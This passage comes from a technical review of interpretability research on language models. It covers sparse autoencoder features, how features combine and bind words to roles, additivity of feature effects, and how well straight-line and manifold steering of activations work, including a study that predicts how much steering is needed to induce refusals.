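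Suppose one concept activates features 1, 2 and 3, another activates 4 and 5, and both together activate 1, 2, 4 and 5. Four of the five expected features are active, so recall is 0.8, and no unexpected ones are, so precision is 1. The measured scores were mostly between 0.8 and 1. Very narrow SAEs scored lower, mainly because fewer of the expected features activated.

The union property failed in language models. Bolik and colleagues compared sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel", and counted how many of the noun's features were no longer active on it after the adjective was added. They tested 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each, in Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters and in three other models. The nouns typically lost between 20% and 60% of their features. In deep layers, the first adjective removed about half, and later adjectives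 removed fewer. In GPT-2, some loss was inevitable because any new feature in its TopK SAEs has to displace an old one.

The count gives a barely active feature the same weight as the strongest one, so these percentages may overstate how much of the activation changed. In the smallest Gemma model, many of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer. About 80% of these were close to zero on the noun, within the range set by their activation threshold, so some may have dropped only slightly. In Mistral 7B, nearly all the lost features had clearly negative values.

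The adjective's meaning may not be the cause either. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, changed 1,000 prompts in six ways and measured how far feature activity shifted in 27 SAEs. For every prompt, adding irrelevant context or a formatting wrapper shifted activity more, on average, than small local edits did. A noun may therefore lose features whenever its surroundings change, even if the new words are unrelated to it.

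Bolik and colleagues considered two other explanations, interference and absorption. To test interference, they added random mixtures of decoder directions to the noun's activation. In some early and middle layers of the Gemma models, this removed about as many features as real adjectives did, but it didn't reproduce the increase in feature loss with depth. Absorption occurs when a narrower feature replaces a general one. Matryoshka SAEs should reduce it, yet their feature loss was similar to that of other designs. This is weak evidence against absorption, because the Matryoshka SAEs were all for Gemma and the others were for different models.

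Signatures still carry some meaning. When Bolik and colleagues grouped text snippets by how many active features they shared, one group was about political conferences. But signatures were usually no better than the original activations at recovering human categories such as birds. In Llama, the best agreement with human categories was 0.30 for signatures and 0.43 for activations, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the three largest Gemma models, signatures from the best SAE scored slightly higher than activations.

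### Combinations missing from the training data

In Bolik and colleagues' artificial data, concepts occurred independently, so every pair could appear during training. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) left some pairs out of the training data. For example, training might include concepts 1 and 2 together, and concepts 2 and 3 together, while concepts 1 and 3 occur together only in the test. An SAE can then learn a feature that appears to detect concept 1 but partly relies on concept 2.

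The SAEs did poorly on the new combinations. To find out why, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the decoder directions and replaced the encoder with an algorithm that searches for the best sparse code for each input. This barely helped. With the true directions, the same algorithm led to about 97% accuracy in detecting a concept in new combinations, so the main problem was that the SAEs had learned the wrong directions.

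This is consistent with the toy result of Bolik and colleagues. Their union test compares an SAE's codes only with one another, so an SAE can pass it even if its features don't match the true concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text, so researchers can't yet test this failure directly in language models.

### Who did what to whom

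A code could preserve all its parts and still lose their arrangement. Suppose "cats" has the vector (1, 2) and "dogs" has (3, 1). If an activation were just the sum of its word vectors, these two words would contribute (4, 3) to both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", so the activation wouldn't show which animal was chasing the other. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that models bind each word, the filler, to its position in the sentence, the role. The binding is a tensor product, which multiplies every coordinate of the filler by every coordinate of the role:

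activation ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Here W is a linear map and b is a constant vector, both fitted to the model. If the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1), "cats" as subject becomes (1, 2, 0, 0) and "dogs" as object becomes (0, 0, 3, 1). Their sum is (1, 2, 3, 1). Swapping the animals gives (3, 1, 1, 2), so the two sentences now have different vectors, and a linear map can recover the subject from the first two coordinates.

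The formula multiplies the word and role vectors in each pair, then adds the results. An SAE with one feature per pair, such as "cats as subject", could therefore represent the sentence with its ordinary linear decoder. But it would need a million features for 50,000 words in 20 roles, whereas the formula needs only 50,020 vectors. The list of features also wouldn't show which ones share a word or a role. In the example, the step from "cats" to "dogs" is (2, −1, 0, 0) for subjects and (0, 0, 2, −1) for objects. These steps are at right angles, so a search for parallelograms among the decoder directions would not reveal that both make the same change of word.

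Zhang and McCoy fitted the formula to sentences such as "the linguist will see the chef", using 77 occupations and five verbs. It accounted for over 90% of the variance in three embedding models and over 60% in three language models. They used the fitted formula to construct SAEs with one feature per filler-role pair. These SAEs explained 92 to 99% of the variance. An SAE can therefore explain most of the variance in activations that have this structure without revealing the structure.

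The structure also predicts what the models do. Researchers often test an activation's role by activation patching, which copies it from one prompt into another. Zhang and McCoy instead calculated the change that the formula predicts when one subject replaces another. Across layers and token positions, the effects of this change on the models' answers correlated with those of ordinary patching at more than 0.999.

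In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) found similar structure in seven language models. In one experiment, they edited a model's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" from the subject to the object. The model then behaved as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

Zhang and McCoy also fitted the formula to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and the formula still worked on sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. If the model had an unrelated direction for every pair of word and role, the other sentences would carry no information about the missing pair's direction. This is good evidence that each pair's direction is made up of parts. It's less clear how far the account extends to ordinary text, where sentences vary in structure, because Zhang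 and McCoy used a single template and chose the fillers and roles by hand.

### A decoder that multiplies features

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, put multiplication into the autoencoder itself. Their encoder is the usual one, but their decoder adds terms for pairs and triples of features:

x̂ = Σ zᵢdᵢ + Σ zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ + Σ zᵢzⱼzₖcᵢⱼₖ

where zᵢ is a feature's strength, dᵢ its own direction, and bᵢⱼ and cᵢⱼₖ are directions for pairs and triples. (The formula leaves out a constant vector.) The bilinear autoencoders described earlier multiply coordinates of the activation, whereas PolySAE multiplies features.

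The main example in the PolySAE paper is "Starbucks", which activates a feature for "star" and another for "coffee". Suppose these features have the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and their interaction has the direction (0, 0, 1). With both features at strength 1, an ordinary SAE can produce only (1, 1, 0), unless it has a separate feature for the company. PolySAE produces (1, 1, 1), which includes a direction that neither feature has alone.

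Koromilas and colleagues argue that PolySAE's product term separates a true compound from two concepts that merely occur together. But the product is nonzero whenever both features are active on a token, and PolySAE would give the same output in both cases if all feature activations were the same.

With 16,384 features there are about 134 million pairs, too many to give each its own learned vector. PolySAE therefore combines the features' strengths into a small number of weighted sums, such as 64, and squares or cubes them. If z₁ and z₂ are the strengths of two features, squaring a·z₁ + b·z₂ produces the term 2ab·z₁z₂, which depends on both. The method adds only about 3% to the parameters of an SAE for GPT-2.

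Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with ordinary SAEs in four models, using three sparsity rules in each. They measured how well the best single feature identified categories such as a text's language or the topic of a news story. The average F1 was about 8 percentage points higher with PolySAE. The gain was roughly 11 to 12 points in GPT-2 and between 1 and 5 points in Gemma-2-2b. PolySAE's features also separated the classes better.

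However, PolySAE did not reconstruct activations better than the ordinary SAE. Its error was higher in seven of the 12 comparisons and lower in three. An ordinary SAE is a PolySAE with its extra terms set to zero, so if activations contained many products of features, the extra terms should have reduced the error. The results are therefore stronger evidence that PolySAE produces cleaner features than that features combine by multiplication in activations.

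The strength of the interaction between two features had almost no correlation with how often they occurred together (0.06). For the covariance of features in an ordinary SAE, the correlation was 0.82. The interaction weights therefore don't simply copy co-occurrence, but random weights would also show almost no correlation with it. Covariance is also a poor baseline because it is calculated from the features' activity and so depends directly on co-occurrence. Ratings by GPT-4o-mini are better evidence that the interactions are meaningful. It rated 70,000 pairs with noticeable interactions, and about 12% scored above 0.9 out of 1 for matching a compound of the two concepts.

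In a steering test on GPT-2, the researchers added the directions of two features to the activation and checked whether the compound concept became more likely. PolySAE's directions did better than an ordinary SAE's for 21 of 27 concepts. With features for Canada and oil, for example, the Keystone XL pipeline appeared in GPT-2's output. Training with interaction terms may have improved the single-feature directions, but the researchers didn't add the direction for the pair, so the test doesn't show that the interaction terms can steer the model.

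### Do effects on behaviour add?

As described earlier, the layers after the decoder can make features' effects depend on one another, and the edges of an attribution graph describe only the original prompt. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how large these dependencies are:

1. For each prompt, they chose the 16 most active features at one layer and one token.
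2. They removed some of these features' contributions and kept the others. They left the rest of the activation alone, including the part that the SAE doesn't reconstruct.
3. They ran the remaining layers and recorded one number, such as the difference between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect verb.
4. They repeated this for 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets. They used 256 to fit the effects and 128 to test the predictions.

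Their additive model has a constant and one effect for each feature, 17 numbers in all. The additivity residual is the share of the variation that the best such model leaves unexplained:

additivity residual = (mean squared error of the best additive fit) / (variance of the outputs)

Suppose there are only two features. The output is 0 with neither, 1 with either alone and 4 with both. The interaction is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2, the amount by which the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate ones. Across the four cases, the outputs have a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 2.25. The best additive fit starts at −0.5 and adds 2 for each feature, so it predicts −0.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 3.5. Every prediction is wrong by 0.5, so the mean squared error is 0.25 and the residual is 0.25/2.25, or about 11% of the variance.

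A small residual can therefore occur alongside a large interaction. The fit gives each feature an effect of 2, its average over cases with and without the other feature. Measuring each feature alone would give an effect of 1 and a prediction of 2 for both together, which is half the actual effect. A low residual shows that some set of additive effects describes the outputs well, but finding those effects may require testing the features in many combinations.

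Ma and colleagues tested six behaviours, including subject-verb agreement, copying a name, recalling facts and comparing numbers, in each of Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, for a total of 18 settings. The median residual ranged from 1.5% to 8.2%, so individual effects explained over 90% of the variation in the typical prompt. In all three models, agreement and copying were more additive than factual recall.

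These figures come from fairly late layers. In Mistral, the residual for copying was 17.7% at layer 8 and 2.0% at layer 24. Additivity increased with depth in eight of nine such comparisons, partly because later features pass through fewer nonlinear steps before the output. The exception was copying in Llama, where the residual rose from 20.0% to 25.6%.

### Are SAE features better units than arbitrary mixtures?

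To check whether the model responds almost additively to any small set of directions, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with rotated mixtures that span the same space and sum to the same total. With three contributions, for example, one mixture could be two-thirds of the first plus two-thirds of the second minus one-third of the third.

The SAE features had a lower median residual than the mixtures in all 18 settings. For agreement in Mistral, the medians were 0.0218 for the features and 0.1196 for the mixtures. The gap was much smaller elsewhere. For number comparison in the same model, for example, the medians were 0.0646 and 0.0656.

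This is some of the better evidence that SAE features are more than an arbitrary way to divide up an activation. But the comparison may favour SAE features. Keeping only the mixture described above leaves the third feature at minus a third of its original strength, and an SAE never produces negative strengths. Keeping a subset of features leaves each one at either zero or its normal strength. The mixtures can therefore push the model into more unusual states, where its response may be less additive.

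### When do pairs matter?

Ma and colleagues next added a term for each of the 120 pairs of features. They judged the predictions by rank fidelity, the correlation between the predicted and actual order of subsets left out of the fitting. Rank fidelity rose in all 18 settings, from an average of 0.9782 to 0.9959. Using terms for 120 randomly chosen triples instead worked less well in every setting, so the improvement didn't come merely from having more terms.

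The practical gain from including pairs was small. The subset that the additive model predicted would have the highest output fell short of the actual best by an average of 2.7% of the range between the best and worst subsets. Including pairs reduced this average shortfall to 0.5%.

Pairs mattered much more when the researchers combined steering directions. They took 16 published features for Llama-3.1 8B, each at a different layer, and tested 1,024 combinations on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 14 subjects. The additive model had a rank fidelity of only 0.5874 and a residual of 64%. Adding pairs to the model raised rank fidelity to 0.7790 and reduced the residual to 39%.

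Part of this difference may arise because the earlier tests recorded scores, while this one recorded accuracy, which changes only when a different answer scores highest. Suppose the correct answer is 1.5 points behind, and each of two directions adds 1 point to it. The effects on the score add exactly, but the answer changes only when both directions are applied. Accuracy is then 0 with neither direction, 0 with either one alone and 1 with both, which gives a residual of 33%. The directions also act at different layers, so a later one applies to an activation that earlier ones have already changed.

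Adding pair terms raised rank fidelity from 0.3170 to 0.7130 in chemistry but lowered it from 0.5062 to 0.4155 in law. It also lowered it slightly in economics, engineering and mathematics. The pairwise model has 137 parameters, so it can overfit when its pair terms capture little real structure.

People who treat SAE features as separate units can cite the small residuals and the comparison with mixtures, while those who emphasise interactions can cite the improvement from pairs and the steering results. The two positions are compatible, because a few interactions can decide which combination is best even when most variation is additive. For example, suppose features A and B each raise an output by 3, but together they still raise it by only 3 because their effects are redundant. Feature C raises it by 2 whether or not A or B is active. Adding the separate effects would favour A and B, with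 a predicted total of 6, but they actually give 3, while A and C give 5.

The small residuals also come from a narrow set of tests. Apart from the steering experiment, Ma and colleagues changed up to 20 features at a time, at one layer and one token. In Gemma-3 1B, the residual for number comparison rose from 4.6% with six features to 8.7% with 20, so larger groups may be less additive. Each test reduced the model's output to one number, so features with additive effects on the choice between "is" and "are" may still interact in their effects on other predictions.

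## Does geometry predict what steering does?

Steering changes an activation while the model runs, in order to change its output. The simplest method adds a multiple of one direction:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is a direction of length 1, and α is the steering coefficient. If v is an SAE feature's decoder direction, adding αv to h changes the activation exactly as raising the feature's strength by α would change the reconstruction. Another common choice for v is the difference between two average activations, such as those for true and false statements.

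In either case the activation moves in a straight line, which can take it off a curve. On a circle of radius 1, the points (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.87) are 120 degrees apart. The midpoint between them is (0.25, 0.43), which is only 0.5 from the centre. For two points an angle θ apart, the midpoint is cos(θ/2) from the centre. If the days of the week are evenly spaced around the circle, this distance is 0.90 for neighbouring days but 0.22 for days three apart, so long moves pass close to the centre.

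Leaving the circle isn't necessarily harmful. The weekday cone in Mistral 7B suggests that the angle encodes the day and the length encodes its strength. If so, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday weakly encodes a point between Tuesday and Wednesday. Whether leaving the circle matters depends on how later layers respond.

### Following a fitted curve

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) tested whether geometry predicts what steering does in Llama 3.1 8B, using questions whose answers are days, months, letters or ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?"

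1. They took activations from layer 28, reduced them to 64 principal components, and averaged those for questions with the same answer.
2. They fitted a smooth curve (a cubic spline) through the averages, in the known order of the answers.
3. They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of probabilities for the possible answers, with one entry for all other tokens. They took square roots of the probabilities first, so that the distance between two lists reflects how little the distributions overlap.
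4. They moved the activation from one answer's average to another's through 50 points, either along the curve or in a straight line, and recorded the outputs.

Probability moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday along the curve. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single day.

The table shows the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the output curve. It also shows how far the outputs strayed from that curve during steering (lower is better).

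| Answers | Distance correlation, along the curve | Distance correlation, straight | Straying, along the curve | Straying, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Straight steering strayed 2.8 times as far on average. (The formula for straying describes an average over the path, but an average of 5.21 would mean almost no overlap with natural outputs. The figures are probably sums over the 50 points, which doesn't affect the ratios.)

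The distance correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers supplied the order of the answers. Suppose the 26 letters were at right angles to one another in both spaces, with no alphabetical structure. Joining them in alphabetical order with straight segments would still make path length proportional to the number of steps in both spaces, so the correlation would be 1.

A circle alone wouldn't produce the jumps. Suppose the model scores each day by the dot product of the activation with that day's vector. If the vectors lie on a circle of radius 1, then at the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday, Tuesday and Wednesday score 0.20, while Monday and Thursday score 0.05. The model would still pass through the days in order, but with less confidence. If each day's vector also has a component of length 1 in a direction of its own, Monday and Thursday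 score 0.55 at the midpoint, and Tuesday and Wednesday still score 0.20. The model would then jump from Monday to Thursday. The jumps therefore suggest that the model uses more than the circle's two dimensions.

The steering comparison also gives the curve an advantage. The curve from Monday to Thursday passes close to the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so it should produce those answers whatever its shape elsewhere. Straight segments from each day to the next would pass through the same averages. The comparison shows that steering in a single straight line is a poor way to reach the values in between, but it tells us less about whether the path between neighbours has to curve.

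### From outputs back to activations

A reverse test avoids part of this problem. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, without using the activation curve. The path they found roughly resembled that curve. For days, it matched with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The results for months and letters were similar, but for ages the R² was only 0.47, compared with 0.24 for a straight line. The search was limited to 32 of the principal components, and the comparison ignored differences in directions in which the curve hardly varies.

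They also tested surfaces by giving the model random walks on a 5 × 5 grid of arbitrary words, from which it learned which words were neighbours. Steering along one coordinate of the fitted surface changed the model's horizontal position on the grid but barely changed its vertical position, and steering along the other coordinate did the reverse. This is useful evidence because the arrangement of the words came from the prompt, so word statistics from training can't explain it.

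In a model trained to predict video of a car in a valley, steering in a straight line produced blurred frames and then a jump, while steering along the activation curve moved the car smoothly. These frames are better evidence than the 0.99 correlation between distances along the activation and output curves. The "output" probabilities for the car's position were calculated from the distances between activations, so the two curves were bound to be related.

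In all these tasks, the answers have a known order, and the model's next output is the answer. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns the activation manifold without labels, but still uses the fitted output curve to judge the results. Wurgaft and colleagues leave open whether refusal or flattery has a comparable shape.

The advantage over straight steering should also depend on how strongly the manifold bends. *Curveball Steering* (2026) varied the curvature of artificial manifolds and found that straight steering failed badly once the curvature was high enough. The disadvantage of straight steering also grew with the size of the move.

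### Changing the mean without changing the spread

*The Shape of Beliefs* provides a clearer test of side effects because the researchers knew exactly what should stay the same. They gave Llama-3.2-1B a long list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one came close to that distribution. When the researchers varied the distribution's mean and kept its standard deviation at 100, the average activations for each mean formed a curve.

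The researchers then steered from a mean of 300 towards a mean of 700. Halfway, the output should have a mean of 500 and the same standard deviation of 100. Steering in a straight line shifted the mean but made the distribution much wider, while steering along a fitted spline kept the standard deviation close to 100. One way to picture the failure is as an equal mixture of the two endpoint distributions, which also has a mean of 500 but has a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²), or about 224.

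Steering with linear probes gave a similar contrast. Steering along the difference between the probes for means of 300 and 700 pushed outputs away from the intended distributions. Changing the probe direction gradually kept the spread steady, but only for means between about 300 and 500. Adding the curve for the mean to the curve for the standard deviation did not predict the activations when both changed. These results all concern numbers, for which the right intermediate output is easy to define.

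A more general remedy is to correct the activation after steering. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trained a diffusion model on activations and used it to move steered activations back towards natural ones. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model steered with SAE features, this improved the trade-off between expressing the concept and writing fluently. The method needs no labelled curve, but better fluency alone doesn't show that the activation returned to the intended concept's manifold.

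### Where a straight direction works

Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a short account of the weekday experiment, acknowledges that steering in a straight line works when the concept itself lies on a straight line. Many practical targets have only two values, such as right and wrong, with no ordered values in between that a straight path could miss.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, studied such a case with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Despite the title, they found two clusters of activations, for correct and incorrect answers, that differ mainly in their averages. Classifying activations by the nearer average, in a subspace of two to eight dimensions, worked about as well as using a trained probe.

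They then added the probe's direction to every token's activation at one layer of Qwen2-7B-Instruct. On 617 questions left out of training, the error rate was 56% without steering. It rose to 61% at a coefficient of −5 and fell only to 52% at +5, a total difference of 9.1 percentage points. Over the same range, a random direction changed the error rate by 0.8 points and a direction at right angles to the probe's changed it by 0.3, so the effect depends on the chosen direction and not merely on disturbing the activation. The effect replicated in five other models.

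This was also not a general direction for truth. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA did poorly on other datasets. In one of those datasets, the direction that separated right from wrong had a cosine similarity of only 0.08 with the TruthfulQA direction, so a linear direction can work for one kind of question and fail for another.

The distance between the two clusters may help predict whether such a direction will work. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that simple measures of separation were strong predictors across several models, but notes that the correlation may have another cause.

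### Choosing SAE features by what they do

When steering with SAE features, the choice of feature can matter more than the path. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which detect something in the text, from output features, which make particular words more likely. One feature in Gemma-2 responded to "primary". Strengthening it a little had no relevant effect, and strengthening it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Strengthening a feature for "hair" in a later layer produced fluent sentences about hair.

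One test for output features multiplies a feature's decoder direction by the unembedding vectors to list the 20 tokens the feature favours most. It then strengthens the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and measures how likely the top-ranked of these tokens becomes. Computing this output score takes one run of the model. In Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, early layers had mostly input features and late layers had mostly output features. Few features scored high as both.

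SAE features at layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model had scored 0.191 in earlier work on AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods. Arad and colleagues reached 0.546 by keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1. But their own rerun without selection scored 0.293, so selection accounts for a 1.9-fold improvement of the 2.9-fold total. At layer 31, selection raised the score only from 0.387 to 0.470. The average with selection also leaves out concepts whose features fell below the threshold, while the averages for other methods include them. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 in the comparisons at both layers.

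The output score tests one feature at a time, but a concept may be split among several. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features with the highest activation statistics were not the best choice. Features whose directions resembled a probe for the target behaviour tended to steer about equally well, which suggests that the neighbours of a useful feature are often useful too.

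### Do close neighbours make a feature easier to steer?

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) asked whether the decoder matrix alone can be used to predict how strongly a feature must be steered to change the model's behaviour. They defined a feature's neighbour density as the average cosine similarity between its decoder direction and the 50 nearest others. For each feature, they found the smallest of eight steering coefficients, from 0.25 to 20, that raised the share of refusals on 100 safety-related prompts by 10 percentage points. They tested only features that were more active on such prompts and had some effect on the output.

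Features with close neighbours generally needed smaller coefficients. The table gives the rank correlation between neighbour density and coefficient for features that reached the threshold.

| Model | Layer (depth) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 (77%) | −0.288 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22 (85%) | −0.512 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 24 (92%) | −0.125 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 (48%) | −0.546 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36 (86%) | −0.327 |
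| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 (47%) | −0.188 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 (72%) | −0.220 |

A rank correlation concerns only the order of the features. When Khan and colleagues tried to predict the coefficient, the R² on held-out features was close to zero, partly because most features had one of the same few coefficients, such as 2, 3 and 5. Someone could use neighbour density to decide which features to try first, but would still have to search for the coefficient.

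In both Gemma models, the relation was weakest in the deepest layer tested, although in the smaller model it grew stronger before weakening. The steering scale may be partly responsible. At layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, the same coefficients steered about 2.5 times as strongly as at layer 22, and many outputs broke down. At layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B, 46% of the features never reached the threshold. In Qwen3-8B, steering was more likely to fail altogether for features with close neighbours. Among the features for which it succeeded, density was unrelated to the coefficient.

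Khan and colleagues suggest that steering one feature also steers its neighbours. If two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding 4 units of the first also moves the activation 2 units along the second. If both features promote refusal, less steering should be enough to make the model refuse. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times as closely aligned with an average refusal direction.

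A simpler explanation is that a feature whose neighbours point towards refusal probably points that way itself, so it would need a smaller coefficient even if the neighbours had no effect. Comparing features that are equally aligned with refusal but differ in neighbour density would distinguish between the two explanations.

Another weakness is that refusals were identified by matching phrases such as "I cannot". In a check of 160 responses, this method found only 57.5% of the refusals, though almost everything it flagged was a real refusal. Khan and colleagues argue that the missed refusals probably make the relation look weaker than it is, but that holds only if the errors are unrelated to the geometry. If crowded features produce more standard phrases, the method would detect more of their refusals. Refusal was also the only behaviour tested, and nobody has yet checked whether features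 with close neighbours cause more side effects.

### The same direction in different contexts

A decoder matrix says nothing about the prompt, which limits how well its geometry can predict a feature's effect. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, break the effect of a small move into three factors:

change in the concept's probability ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

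J is the matrix that converts small changes in the activation into changes in the next-token scores. The vector r is 1 for each token that expresses the concept and 0 for the rest. In both the standard deviations σ and the correlation, each token is weighted by its current probability.

The first factor, capacity, is how much the move changes the scores. In four models, it was concentrated in the equivalent of about 23 to 47 directions, roughly 1% of the residual stream, and these directions changed with the context. The second factor, responsiveness, depends on how likely the concept already is. If the concept's tokens have a total probability of p, responsiveness is σ(r) = √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when p is 50% but about 0.1 when p is 1%. The third factor, alignment, is whether the changes favour the concept's tokens or others.

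Across 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, while low alignment could make a direction suppress its own concept. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to directions with high capacity, steering improved by 17 to 118%, depending on the model, and concept-detection accuracy fell by only 3%. The geometry that matters for steering therefore includes how sensitive the later layers are, as well as how features or activations are arranged.

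### Does successful steering show what the model uses?

Steering can produce the right answer without recreating the state in which the model normally produces it. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered two models with vectors averaged from examples of a task, such as translation into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the natural change in the activation. Inserting the natural activation at the same layer instead had less than 2% of the effect of replacing the activations at that layer and all later ones. They chose these two cases because steering worked well there, so the result doesn't show how common the mismatch is.

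In a stricter test, they trained a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one, then changed the internal value of a written state without changing the text. The model applied the next move to the new value in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for control edits. When they changed the next move, the answer changed to match, so the model was computing from the edited value.

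Manifold steering is less open to the objection about size because it inserts points on a curve through averages of natural activations. It shows that later layers turn different positions on the curve into the corresponding answers. But Wurgaft and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 28, after it had finished the addition, which Feucht and colleagues traced to layer 18. Their results therefore concern how the model reads out an answer and don't show how it computed that answer. The earlier replacements of starting days and character counts come closer to the stricter test because the model had to use the new value in a further computation.

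As with the month features, we don't yet know whether the model uses the curve as a continuous whole. To test this, researchers could fit the curve for ages without any examples whose answer is 45, steer to a point on the curve between 44 and 46, and see whether the model answers "45". As a control, they could steer to a point on a straight line between 44 and 46. If both methods produced the right answer equally often, the order of the points would matter for steering, but the bend between them would not.
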